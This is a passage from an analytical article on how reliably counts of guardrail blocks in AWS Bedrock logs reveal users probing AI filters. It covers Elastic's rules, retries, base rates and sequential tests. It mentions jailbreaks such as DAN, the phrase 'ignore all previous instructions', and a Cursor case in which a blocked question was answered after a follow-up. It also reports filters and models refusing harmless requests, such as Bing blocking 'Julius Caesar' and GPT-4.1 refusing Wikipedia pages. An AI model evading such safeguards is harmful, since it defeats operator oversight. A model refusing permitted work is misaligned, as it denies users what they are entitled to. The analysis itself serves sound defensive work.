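A shared identity also hides real probing. If the shop's assistant triggers the rule every day, an extra 20 blocks from one determined customer may go unnoticed. The shop can find that customer only if its application records who sent each message and the rule groups blocks by customer instead of by the shared identity. OpenAI, for example, lets developers send an identifier for each end user.

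One person with several identities creates the opposite problem. Someone with two sets of credentials could receive five single-label blocks an hour on each, ten in all, and never trigger the rule.

Some records may not identify a user. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* excludes records with an empty `user.id`, a check that was missing from its 2024 version. The content filter rule still lacks this check and would presumably count all such records as if they came from one user.

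### Other rules that count the same blocks

Elastic has several other rules for Bedrock logs, and most of them rest on the same idea, that repetition suggests intent:

| What the rule counts | When it raises an alert |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks for a topic that the customer has banned | More than five for one user |
| Blocks for sensitive information | More than five for one user |
| Blocks for profanity and other listed words | More than five for one user |
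| Violations of any kind | More than one for the same user, model and cloud account |
| Blocked requests that broke more than one kind of policy | One request is enough |
| Requests sent without a guardrail | More than five for one user |

Some of the descriptions are stronger than the evidence supports. For instance, the description of the word rule, which Elastic added in November 2024, presents repeated blocks as persistent misuse or attempts to probe the model's denied topics. But someone who swears at a chatbot six times in an hour could trigger the rule without trying to probe the model.

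One request can count towards several of these rules. In the sample log that chrisberkhout posted, one message breaks a ban on the topic "Robbing A Bank" and also gets a high-confidence misconduct label. Six such messages would trigger the content filter rule, the topic rule, the rule for violations of any kind and the rule for requests that break several policies. If all six came within five minutes and all four rules ran on the same schedule, the reviewer could get about two dozen alerts, which would look like a lot of evidence even though they all came from the same six messages.

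These rules all depend on a guardrail's decisions or on the absence of a guardrail, so they miss refusals by the model itself. Elastic Security Labs' post *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations* includes a sample query that looks for these refusals. It searches the model's answers for the phrase "I cannot provide any information about" and selects users with at least three such answers in a day. This could catch some carefully worded requests that get past a filter, but it would miss refusals worded differently, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that".

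### What the reviewer is supposed to do

Elastic attaches a guide to the content filter rule. It gives the reviewer five steps:

1. Identify the account whose prompts caused the blocks, and consider whether it should be doing this kind of thing.
2. Look into other alerts about the account from the past 48 hours.
3. If the user is a person, check whether the activity took place at a normal time of day.
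4. Read the account's prompts and responses from the past 24 hours.
5. If somebody may have taken over the account, work out which models they used and what they asked.

The fourth step is the most useful for judging whether someone is probing, because the reviewer reads what the person wrote instead of seeing only a number. It also covers 24 hours instead of one, so the reviewer may see ordinary work around the blocked requests. The fraud analyst's six scam messages would make sense almost immediately to anyone who read them.

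The second step needs some care, since the other alerts may be repeats or may come from related rules.

Much of the guide seems to be written for a different danger, an intruder using stolen credentials. That would explain the question about the time of day and the later instructions to check whether "the attacker" is moving on to other Bedrock services and to find out how the intruder got in. These are sensible checks for a break-in, but they reveal little about whether a legitimate user was testing the filter, since people with innocent purposes, such as novelists, may also work at night.

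Elastic also links the alert to "LLM Jailbreak" and "LLM Prompt Injection", two techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Of the six labels, only PROMPT_ATTACK directly concerns such techniques, but the alert points to them even when all six of an account's blocks were for misconduct.

The guide reduces Elastic's two false-positive cases, new model deployments and policy tests, to a single check of whether the user is carrying out such a test. That check covers the authorised tester in the example, but not the analyst, the novelist or the program that resends old messages. The rule for requests that break several policies has a broader list of false positives, including "legitimate misunderstanding by users or overly strict policies". Both explanations apply equally to the content filter rule, because its blocks come from the same guardrails.

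Elastic doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figure for the rule, such as its precision or the share of harmless accounts it flags. It also doesn't explain why the threshold is five. The Elastic Security Labs post discusses the choice of threshold only for a different sample query, which looks for unusually long requests. For that query, Elastic chose a simple number based on experience. Elastic also writes in the post that it expects standardised log fields to reduce false positives, but it gives no measurements.

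The September 2026 update labels the rule "Noise: Low". According to Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components*, noise tags describe how a rule behaves when a customer runs it, not what it detects, so a rule that raises one alert a month is low-noise even if every alert is wrong.

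## How harmless use produces repeated blocks

Six blocks in an hour can come from a conversation, a script or a normal day's work, as well as from the new deployments and policy tests that Elastic mentions. These causes leave different traces in the log, so a reviewer who can read the prompts can often tell which one caused the blocks.

### One message, several blocks

Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so one blocked message can cause a block on every later turn. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, describes an assistant built on Bedrock that stores each conversation in a database and sends the full history with every request.

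Suppose that a customer writes to a bank's assistant:

| Turn | Customer's message | Guardrail checks the whole history | Guardrail checks only the latest message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Are you open on Saturday? | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | My nephew got a text saying "Pay £200 or everyone sees the photos". How does this scam work? | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | OK, can I talk to someone in the branch? | Blocked | Passes |
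| 4 | Do I need an appointment? | Blocked | Passes |
| 5 | What time do you close? | Blocked | Passes |

The filter blocks the second message as misconduct because it asks how a kind of extortion works. The program keeps that message in the history, so the filter blocks the next three turns as well. This assumes the filter rates the old message the same way each time, which it may not do as the text around it grows. One message has now produced four blocks, and two more questions within the hour would trigger Elastic's rule if each block had a single HIGH label.

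The customer can't see any of this. He sees only that the assistant didn't tell him when the bank closes, so he may well ask again in different words. Anyone reading the log would then see a blocked request being reworded, which looks more suspicious than the question about the scam did.

Reviewers who can read the prompts can spot this cause easily, because each prompt contains the whole of the previous one and the offending sentence is always in the same place. Bedrock's detailed trace also gives the number of characters the guardrail received and the number it checked. If the guardrail checks the whole history, both numbers grow with every turn.

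Other providers' filters can behave the same way. Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after one of its classifiers intervenes, by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it or by clearing the history. If they continue without a reset, the classifier will keep intervening.

Developers who use Bedrock can avoid the repeated blocks by putting the latest message in a field called `guardContent`. Once any message contains this field, the content filter skips everything outside it. In a sample trace from AWS, the guardrail checked only 39 of 72 characters, which matches the length of the user's question without the instruction before it. Some checks, such as word filters, still apply to text outside the field, so an old message with a swear word might keep causing blocks.

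Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an option that automatically marks the latest user message. The option is off by default and is presented as a way to improve performance and reduce costs in long conversations, so a developer trying to reduce mistaken alerts could easily overlook it.

The toolkit also has a different remedy, which is on by default. According to Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, when a Bedrock guardrail intervenes, the toolkit overwrites the user's message in the history so that the old message doesn't trigger the guardrail again when the user asks a follow-up question.

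Checking only the latest message leaves blocked text where the model can still read it, a problem that overwriting avoids. A user of the code editor Cursor reported this problem in a bug report, *Blocked messages (BeforeSubmitPrompt hook returns continue: false) are still included in later LLM context/history*. After a check blocked his question about the best basketball player in history, he wrote "answer the question above", and the model did. A developer who uses `guardContent` to get a cleaner count should therefore remove blocked messages as well. Checking only the latest message could also miss a harmful request spread over several turns.

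A model's refusal can also add to the count of blocks. Strands Agents gives sample output from a guardrail that only records what it would have blocked. A request about making a bomb produces one entry for the request and another for the model's refusal, apparently because the refusal mentions explosives. If a customer filtered only responses, a guardrail could block this refusal and log it as if the model had written something harmful.

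### Retries and agents

A program whose request is blocked may try again. An AWS announcement, which appears online as HKU SPACE's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), lists "retry" among the actions an application can take after a guardrail check. Retrying often leads to another block. Anthropic warns that resending a declined request to the same model usually fails, and recommends trying a different model.

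Retries multiply in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Say an employee asks an agent to compare two suspicious invoices. The agent examines each invoice in a separate step and may retry a failed step three times. If the filter blocks every attempt, the log contains eight blocks:

2 steps × (1 first attempt + 3 retries) = 8

The employee wrote one message and may not know that anything went wrong until the agent gives up.

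The text that causes the blocks may also come from a tool or another agent. In a post on its security blog, AWS recommends checking all data before it reaches the model, including data from these sources. It also warns that one badly configured agent can pass the next agent text that violates the rules. If each agent has its own guardrail, the same text could cause a block at every stage.

Bedrock's built-in check is narrower than this. According to AWS, a guardrail attached to a conversation examines the text the model writes but not the results that tools return. An agent could therefore fetch a news report about a kidnapping and trigger a block only when the model summarises it.

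Automatic retries are usually easy to recognise because the same text comes back within seconds, faster than anyone could type it, and often at regular intervals. They are harder to recognise if an agent rewords the failed step before trying again, because the log then looks much more like a person's work. The reviewer then needs the agent's own record of the task, which should show a single instruction from the user.

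### Batch jobs and specialist work

A batch job sends many documents to a model or filter, for example to summarise or sort them, so even a low rate of flags can produce a large count. Dai, Lurie and colleagues ran such a job for their research in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues at regular intervals to several AI systems, including OpenAI's content filter, the moderation endpoint.

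The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, or about 75 in each round. Four fifths of the flags were for violence. The flagged text included articles about television police dramas and a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. At this rate, a program that processed 250 pages an hour would collect about six flags in that hour. Bedrock's filter would presumably flag a different share. The pages also concerned social issues, so recipes or car manuals should produce far fewer flags.

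A nightly batch job can also trigger the same blocks on every run without anyone noticing. Anthropic, for instance, marks a declined request in a batch as "succeeded".

The prompts in a batch typically begin with the same instruction, followed by a different document each time. They arrive at a steady pace, and most are not blocked. To check this last clue, the reviewer has to look up how many requests the account made in total.

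People whose work concerns crime can build up blocks in much the same way, but more slowly. If the fraud analyst spends the morning on one kind of scam, her messages all resemble each other, and a filter that blocks the first will probably block the rest for the same reason. In that case, her six blocks aren't independent of each other.

Her log would contain different questions about one subject, mixed with ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter to a customer. It would probably look similar the following week. Her colleagues' block counts are also worth checking. If most of the fraud team have similar counts, the job explains the blocks better than anything about her.

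### Changes to the filter or the model

Sometimes a user repeats last month's request exactly and the system reacts differently. To measure such changes, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model each Wikipedia page every two weeks with the instruction "repeat after me", and counted each model's refusals. They used the same version of every page throughout, so changes in the text could not explain changes in the number of refusals.

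Refusal rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues point out that both topics were in the news at the time, but they can only speculate about why the rates changed.

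These percentages cover very few pages. The researchers chose at most ten for each topic, so the rise for Israel represents four pages or fewer, and the rise for abortion represents two. Models also give different answers to the same prompt by chance. To check that the increase for abortion was real, the researchers sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
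| --- | --- |
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts with the page on abortion, the model neither repeated the text nor openly refused. The result for the page on anti-abortion movements is the most surprising, because GPT-4.1 had not refused that page during the regular monitoring. A single attempt would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's usual behavior. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase.

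The stated reason for a refusal was often unrelated to danger. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, though the model did not apply this reason very consistently. For example, it declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. An operator who counts refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would count these refusals too.

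The study is less direct evidence about block counts because the sudden changes were in the models' own refusals, while the moderation endpoint stayed the same between public updates. AWS, by contrast, applies updates to its guardrails automatically.

A change of this kind appears in the log as a prompt that used to pass and now fails. The reviewer can test for it by resending an old prompt, preferably 20 times rather than once if the model is the likely cause.

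### What duplicated messages show

Retries, re-sent history and scheduled jobs all put the same text into a log more than once, so repetition is not necessarily a sign of persistence. The best available figures come from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), a study of hostile and manipulative messages to chatbots.

The study used 777,453 English conversations from 2023, with about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models, and from a related demonstration site.

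The researchers checked every message against a list of text patterns for things like insults, threats and jailbreaks, and against the labels from OpenAI's moderation system that came with the data. At least one of these two detectors flagged 4.96% of the messages.

Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. Jailbreaks were the most repetitive, with 6,403 flags but only 2,199 different texts. One version of "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak that people share online, appeared 191 times.

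The data contain no user identifiers, so those 191 copies could have come from 191 people or from one. Either way, a message's wording is better evidence of intent than its repetition. A message that orders the model to ignore its rules is good evidence of a deliberate attempt even if it appears only once. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of jailbreak flags, and it classified 82.4% of them as correct.

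Repeats were also common among messages that no detector had flagged. More than a third of all opening messages in the collection were repeats. This makes sense on a website for comparing models, where the obvious approach is to give each model the same prompt.

Within a single account, exact copies are a weak sign of probing a filter. A filter will probably treat the same words the same way each time, so someone looking for its limits would learn more by changing them. A model's refusals are less predictable. GPT-4.1 refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, so someone who kept resending it would soon have received a response that wasn't an explicit refusal. Resending the same text can therefore be a deliberate tactic against a model, though a faulty program also does this.

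Zeng and colleagues also compared the list of patterns with the moderation system's labels for harassment and hate. The two agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.122, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Of 31,755 messages that matched the patterns, the moderation system labelled only 3,240 as harassment or hate.

The detectors give different results because they detect different things. A polite request for a racist joke contains toxic content but doesn't attack the chatbot, while "ignore all previous instructions" puts pressure on the chatbot but contains nothing toxic. The choice of detector therefore affects both how many users a company investigates and which ones.

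The judge considered only 37.6% of 551 sampled pattern matches genuine. The false matches included fiction, pasted text and computer code. The pattern for demanding language also matched prompts that ended in "yes or no?", which are common in sorting tasks. A researcher who used such prompts to have a chatbot sort 500 film reviews could receive 500 flags for demanding language. These accuracy figures are uncertain because a human checked only a small part of the judge's work.

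The study also suggests that blocks may lead to further blocks. After an answer that contained an apology, the moderation system flagged 1.73% of users' next messages as harassment or hate, compared with 0.64% after other answers. Refusals had a similar association with hostility. Perhaps people who can't get an answer get annoyed and swear at the chatbot, and an insult filter then blocks their messages. Zeng and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the apologies caused the hostility, and difficult conversations could well produce more of both.

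These rates don't apply directly to an ordinary product, because many people visited the arena to test models. Zeng and colleagues warn that it attracted a lot of jailbreaks and sexual content. A bank's assistant would presumably receive far fewer copied jailbreaks, so a larger share of its duplicates might come from software.

### Warnings and suspensions for ordinary users

Some companies have automatically warned or suspended users over blocked prompts. In two cases from 2023 and 2024, the users were apparently doing nothing harmful.

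Microsoft's Bing Image Creator makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft may automatically suspend users for a time after repeated violations, and may permanently restrict them after several suspensions (*What is Image Creator?*). In July 2023, users complained that they couldn't even get a picture of an apple, and the tool had shut some people out for an hour (PiunikaWeb, 2023).

That September, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that the tool blocked every prompt that contained "Julius Caesar", including one in which he was petting a cat. It accepted "Caesar" on its own, as well as Nero and Caligula. Microsoft told 404 Media that it was taking "a measured approach", which could mean blocking prompts that didn't seem harmful to users.

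The filter seems to have become stricter in early October. OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) records that people had used the tool to make pictures of cartoon characters in the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that Microsoft responded by blocking more prompts. The journalist Jez Corden wrote in Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days* that he had made cartoon zombie scenes one week and couldn't make them the next.

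Corden also tried the "surprise me" button, which has the tool supply the prompt. The tool blocked these prompts about 30% of the time. It isn't clear whether Microsoft counted these blocks against the user. If it did, a user who hadn't typed anything would have received about three violations in ten clicks.

According to the same article, another user lost access after asking for "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots". PetaPixel's *Online Protest Planned Over DALL-E 3 Censorship* (2023) describes a screenshot in which the tool blocked a simple pencil sketch of a cherry and warned that more violations might lead to suspension. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* quotes a notice from the tool saying that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". Microsoft was therefore warning users that more blocks might lead to suspension while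 acknowledging that a block might be an error.

Most of these stories come from individual users, so we can't tell from them how often the tool suspended people by mistake. But Microsoft did acknowledge a problem. When a user asked about the blocks on 8 October, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin replied, "This is weird - checking", according to Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator*. Three days later, he said the company was improving the moderation system, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*.

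The 2024 case involved a topic that OpenAI wanted to protect. That September, the company released o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden reasoning before they answer. Some users tried to make the models reveal this reasoning, and OpenAI emailed them to "halt this activity" or risk losing access. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* and other news coverage of the warnings relied largely on a report by Ars Technica.

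Some people who received warnings were certainly probing. 80 Level names Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to jailbreak the models. Other warnings are harder to explain. PC Gamer reported that one user received them whenever a prompt contained the words "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got one after telling the model to say nothing about its reasoning trace. If these accounts are accurate, the system was probably reacting to the phrase rather than to what the person wanted.

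A user on OpenAI's forum had a similar experience, though they had no interest in the secrecy of o1's hidden reasoning. In *O1 responses constantly removed for supposedly violating terms of use*, the user complains that the moderation system kept cutting conversations short, especially when they asked o1 to reflect on itself. They wanted to talk about how the model's constant reminders to itself about its guidelines resembled their own anxiety.

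## How much a count of blocks can prove

Six blocks are evidence of probing only if probing accounts reach six more often than other accounts do. Even then, a reviewer needs to know how common probing is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the alert = likelihood ratio × odds before the alert

Odds are another way to write a probability, so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of probing mean a probability of 90%. The odds before the alert come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the alert rate among probing accounts divided by the alert rate among accounts that aren't probing.

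### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In one hour, 10,000 accounts use a company's model, and 10 of them are probing. Of those 10, 60% are blocked more than five times, which gives 6 true alerts. Each of the other 9,990 accounts sends 20 requests, and the filter wrongly blocks each request with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others.

A harmless account then has almost no chance of reaching six blocks. There are 38,760 ways to choose six requests out of 20, so the chance of exactly six blocks is:

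38,760 × 0.005⁶ × 0.995¹⁴ ≈ 6 in 10 billion

Seven or more blocks are so much rarer that including them barely changes the total chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by that total, or about a billion. The odds before the alert were 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are about a million to one. A company that ran this check every hour would get a false alert about once every 20 years.

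If 1% of the harmless accounts have a conversation or a program that keeps triggering the same block, they produce about 100 false alerts alongside the 6 true ones, and precision falls to about 6%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.01 = 60, and the odds that an account with an alert is probing are 60 to 999, or roughly 1 to 17.

The alert is still evidence, since it raises the probability of probing from 0.1% to about 6%, but that's a poor basis for suspending anybody. To be 90% certain, the reviewer needs odds of 9 to 1, which requires further evidence that multiplies the current odds by about 150 (9 × 999 ÷ 60). The order and wording of the requests might provide it, but a second alert from the same six blocks can't, because it adds no new information.

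### Independence matters more than the threshold

The first result was so strong because the blocks were independent, not because six is a demanding threshold. This table shows how many of the 9,990 harmless accounts would trigger an alert at different thresholds:

| Blocks needed for an alert | False alerts if blocks are independent | False alerts if 1% of harmless accounts repeat a block |
| --- | --- | --- |
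| 3 | 1.3 | About 101 |
| 4 | 0.03 | About 100 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | About 100 |

A threshold of four blocks would be very convincing evidence of probing if each block were independent of the others. When the same request is blocked repeatedly, a threshold of six is hardly better than three, and a program that keeps retrying for an hour would pass even a threshold of 20.

Even if a vendor accurately quotes the filter's false positive rate per request, a company can't tell from it whether the wrong blocks fall at random or mostly on a few accounts. The harmless accounts send 199,800 requests between them, so a rate of 0.5% means 999 wrong blocks. If those blocks fall at random, only one or two accounts get more than two. But they could also all fall on 100 accounts whose requests the filter blocks half the time, perhaps because of what those people work on. These accounts would average ten blocks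 each, and 98% of them would get at least six.

Password logins show a similar pattern. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, cite Brostoff and Sasse's study of logins at a large university, which found that allowing ten failed attempts instead of three would prevent many unnecessary lockouts and hardly affect the number of missed attacks. So a higher threshold can help when the errors come from forgetful people.

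A count of blocks is much less useful when software makes the requests. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, examined eight years of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Legitimate users rarely failed more than ten times before they got in. The researchers manually checked the legitimate cases with more than 20 failures, and all of them appeared to be automated logins set up with the wrong password.

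### How the base rate limits precision

Intrusion detection researchers met this problem long before companies filtered prompts. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain traces of an intrusion.

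Suppose a detector catches every intrusion. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, its precision is about 66%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, its precision is only about 2%, even though an error rate of 0.1% seems excellent. Catching more intrusions improves precision far less than reducing false alarms does. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 still has a precision of about 58%.

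The same is true of the invented company. If all ten probing accounts triggered the alert instead of six, precision would rise only from about 6% to 9%. To reach 90% precision with six true alerts, the company would have to cut the share of harmless accounts that trigger the alert from one in 100 to one in 15,000.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how people respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations suggested that most would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false. A reviewer at the invented company would see about 17 false alerts for every true one.

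*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate problem to users, few of whom are hackers. Acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper therefore proposes waiting for more signals before acting. For blocked prompts, this would help only if the later blocks gave the reviewer new information. A second batch of blocks wouldn't by itself point to probing, because a program stuck in a loop will produce one at least as reliably as a determined prober.

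The unit of analysis matters too, as Axelsson points out. If every harmless employee's account had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alert in each of 160 working hours, 80% of the accounts would trigger at least one in a month. If the same 1% of accounts triggered the alert every hour, the monthly figure would stay at 1%. A company that quotes a false alarm rate should therefore give the period and say whether it counts alerts or accounts.

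The base rate is hard to establish for language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, puts the share of malicious queries in real use at roughly 8%, based on two earlier studies. At that rate, by the paper's calculation, if a detector caught 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only 44% of the queries it flagged would be malicious.

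The 8% can't simply replace the 0.1% in the worked example. It is a share of queries, whereas the example needs a share of accounts, and one persistent user can send hundreds of queries. Malicious requests aren't always probing either. Still, the difference is large enough to change what the same alert means. With a likelihood ratio of 60, the results are:

| Share of accounts that are probing | Probability of probing after the alert |
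| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 8% | 84% |

An alert on a public website that attracts jailbreakers could therefore deserve much more attention than the same alert at an insurance company.

Near the bottom of this range, even very accurate classifiers are often wrong when they flag content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a rule that 0.1% of content breaks. If a language model wrongly flags another 0.1% of the content, about half of its flags are mistakes. Experts who checked such mistakes typically found borderline content rather than plainly innocent content. The fraud analyst's scam messages are borderline in the same way.

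The likelihood ratio isn't a fixed property of an alert, because it depends on which harmless accounts the company has. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures this for a related task. One detector scored well on the usual measure, AUROC. Its score of 0.879 means that a randomly chosen hijacked run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 88% of the time. But with attacks in 2% of runs, and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision depended heavily on the harmless runs:

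| Harmless runs in the test | Precision | Implied likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary runs only | 11.7% | 6.5 |
| A mixture, 27% of them difficult | 7.6% | 4 |
| Difficult runs only | 3.9% | 2 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. When attacks make up only 0.1% of runs, precision with the mixture falls to 0.4%, or one correct alert in 250. These detectors look for hijacked agents, so the figures don't apply to blocked prompts. But a bank with a large fraud department would presumably have more harmless accounts with six blocked requests than a florist would, so the same alert would be weaker evidence at the bank.

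### The effect of volume

So far, every harmless account has sent 20 requests. A service identity, which all of an application's users share, may send thousands. Even if every block is independent and the error rate stays at 0.5%, the chance of an alert rises steeply:

| Requests in the hour | Expected wrong blocks | Chance of six or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 6 in 10 billion |
| 200 | 1 | 0.06% |
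| 1,000 | 5 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 93% |

At 2,000 requests, the alert is almost no evidence of probing, because the service identity triggers it 93% of the time when nobody is probing. Even if probing always triggered the alert, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08.

An error rate per request can mislead when the decision concerns a whole account, because it may understate the risk for heavy users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tests for this problem in a trap for people who try to copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. The system gives each user a suspicion score and reacts when the score exceeds 0.6. The test simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each, as well as several kinds of heavy user.

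Among the simulated groups of heavy users, the most suspicious was students cramming for an exam with rapid questions about definitions. Its score reached 0.57 at the 95th percentile, uncomfortably close to the limit, but no user in any of the heavy-user groups triggered the trap. Real students may behave less predictably than simulated ones.

### Counts, rates and distinct requests

One obvious correction for volume is to divide blocks by requests. Another is to count each distinct request only once, so that retries don't add up. The two corrections solve different problems, as these invented accounts show:

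| Account | Requests | Blocks | Block rate | Distinct blocked requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that retries one request | 20 | 12 | 60% | 1 |
| Service identity | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Fraud analyst | 40 | 6 | 15% | 6 |
| Prober who sends little else | 12 | 6 | 50% | 6 |
| Prober who also does ordinary work | 200 | 6 | 3% | 6 |

The raw count would flag all five. Using the block rate would avoid flagging the service identity, but the retrying program has a higher rate than either prober. Counting distinct requests would avoid flagging the program but would still flag the service identity. No threshold on either measure, or on both together, would catch both probers without also flagging the fraud analyst.

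A block rate, the share of an account's requests that are blocked, doesn't show the absolute number of blocks, so a busy account could make 100 serious attempts in a week and still have a low rate. The rate is also unreliable for small samples. Javed and Paxson compare 25 failures in 50 logins with 2 in 4, where the rates are equal but the 2 failures could easily be bad luck. They therefore count failures in batches with a fixed number of login attempts. A company could do the same with blocks, for example by counting them in every 50 requests instead of every hour.

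Herley and Schechter recommend counting distinct failures for logins, because a badly configured program may keep submitting the same wrong password. It's less clear which prompts count as distinct. A chat program that resends the conversation produces a slightly longer text each time, so a check for exact copies would treat every turn as new. A check that ignores small differences may count a prober's careful rewordings as one request. Discarding exact copies would also hide someone who resends a refused request in the hope of a different answer.

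Network security offers some evidence about counts and rates. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) studied scanners, which are computers that contact many addresses on a network to find vulnerable machines. Scanners often fail to connect because they don't know which addresses are in use. The researchers first compared how many different addresses each outside computer had failed to reach. This count didn't separate scanners from other computers, partly because some scanners work much faster than others.

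The share of failed addresses worked far better. Most of the known scanners and other hostile computers failed to connect to most of the addresses they tried. The unclassified computers split sharply into two groups, one with failure rates near 0% and the other near 100%. A company could look for a similar split in its own logs, but people with specialist jobs would probably fall between the two groups.

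### A test that updates after every request

Jung and colleagues used this difference to build a test that needs no fixed window or number of attempts. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, Λ, for each outside computer. Λ starts at 1 and changes whenever the computer contacts an address for the first time. Let θ₀ be the probability that a harmless computer's attempt succeeds, and θ₁ the same probability for a scanner. The update rule is:

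- after a success, multiply Λ by θ₁ ÷ θ₀
- after a failure, multiply Λ by (1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)

The user also chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of flagging a harmless computer, and β, the lowest acceptable chance of catching a scanner. These determine when the test stops:

- if Λ reaches β ÷ α or more, the test concludes that the computer is a scanner
- if Λ falls to (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α) or less, it concludes that the computer is harmless
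- otherwise, it waits for the next attempt

With success rates of 80% for harmless computers and 20% for scanners, each failure multiplies Λ by 4 and each success divides it by 4. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. A computer that fails twice, succeeds once and then keeps failing would produce this sequence:

| Attempt | Outcome | Λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Failure | 4 |
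| 2 | Failure | 16 |
| 3 | Success | 4 |
| 4 | Failure | 16 |
| 5 | Failure | 64 |
| 6 | Failure | 256, so the test stops |

Four failures in a row would have been enough for the test to flag a computer as a scanner. On data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test caught 96% of scanners, and 96% of the computers it flagged were scanners. A rule that flagged a computer only after it had tried 20 different addresses produced no false alerts but caught only 15% of scanners. Another rule, which flagged any computer that tried five addresses within a minute, was wrong in 38.5% of its alerts.

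These results probably make the test look better than it is. Nobody knew for certain which computers were scanners, so Jung and colleagues classed many as suspect because of their high failure rates, which are also what the test detects. They call the argument "nearly circular", but support it by showing that the suspect computers otherwise resembled known hostile ones.

The chosen error limit doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. An α of 0.01 would allow about 100 false alerts among the 9,990 harmless accounts in the worked example. If one account in 1,000 is probing, Λ has to reach about 9,000 (9 × 999) before we can be 90% certain that a particular account is probing. If each failure still multiplied Λ by 4, that would take seven failures in a row instead of four.

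### Where the comparison with prompts fails

One could apply the same test to prompts by counting each block as a failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harmless requests pass 99.5% of the time and a prober's requests pass 50% of the time. Each block then multiplies Λ by 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100, and each pass roughly halves it. Two blocks in a row give a Λ of 10,000, enough for 90% certainty. The fraud analyst's six blocks in a row would give a trillion.

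This result is absurd because the update rule treats each attempt as independent evidence, and the analyst's scam messages are too similar for that. The correct factor for the second block is its probability for a probing account divided by its probability for a harmless one, *given the first block*. If a harmless account has a 40% chance of another block after the first, the second block multiplies the odds by only 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. If the same holds for the next four, all six blocks together multiply the odds by about 300.

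Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their simple formula no longer holds when attempts influence one another. They expect that failures will tend to follow failures, which makes the test reach a conclusion sooner. This is useful if the computer is a scanner, but if it is running a program that resends blocked messages, the test raises a false alarm sooner.

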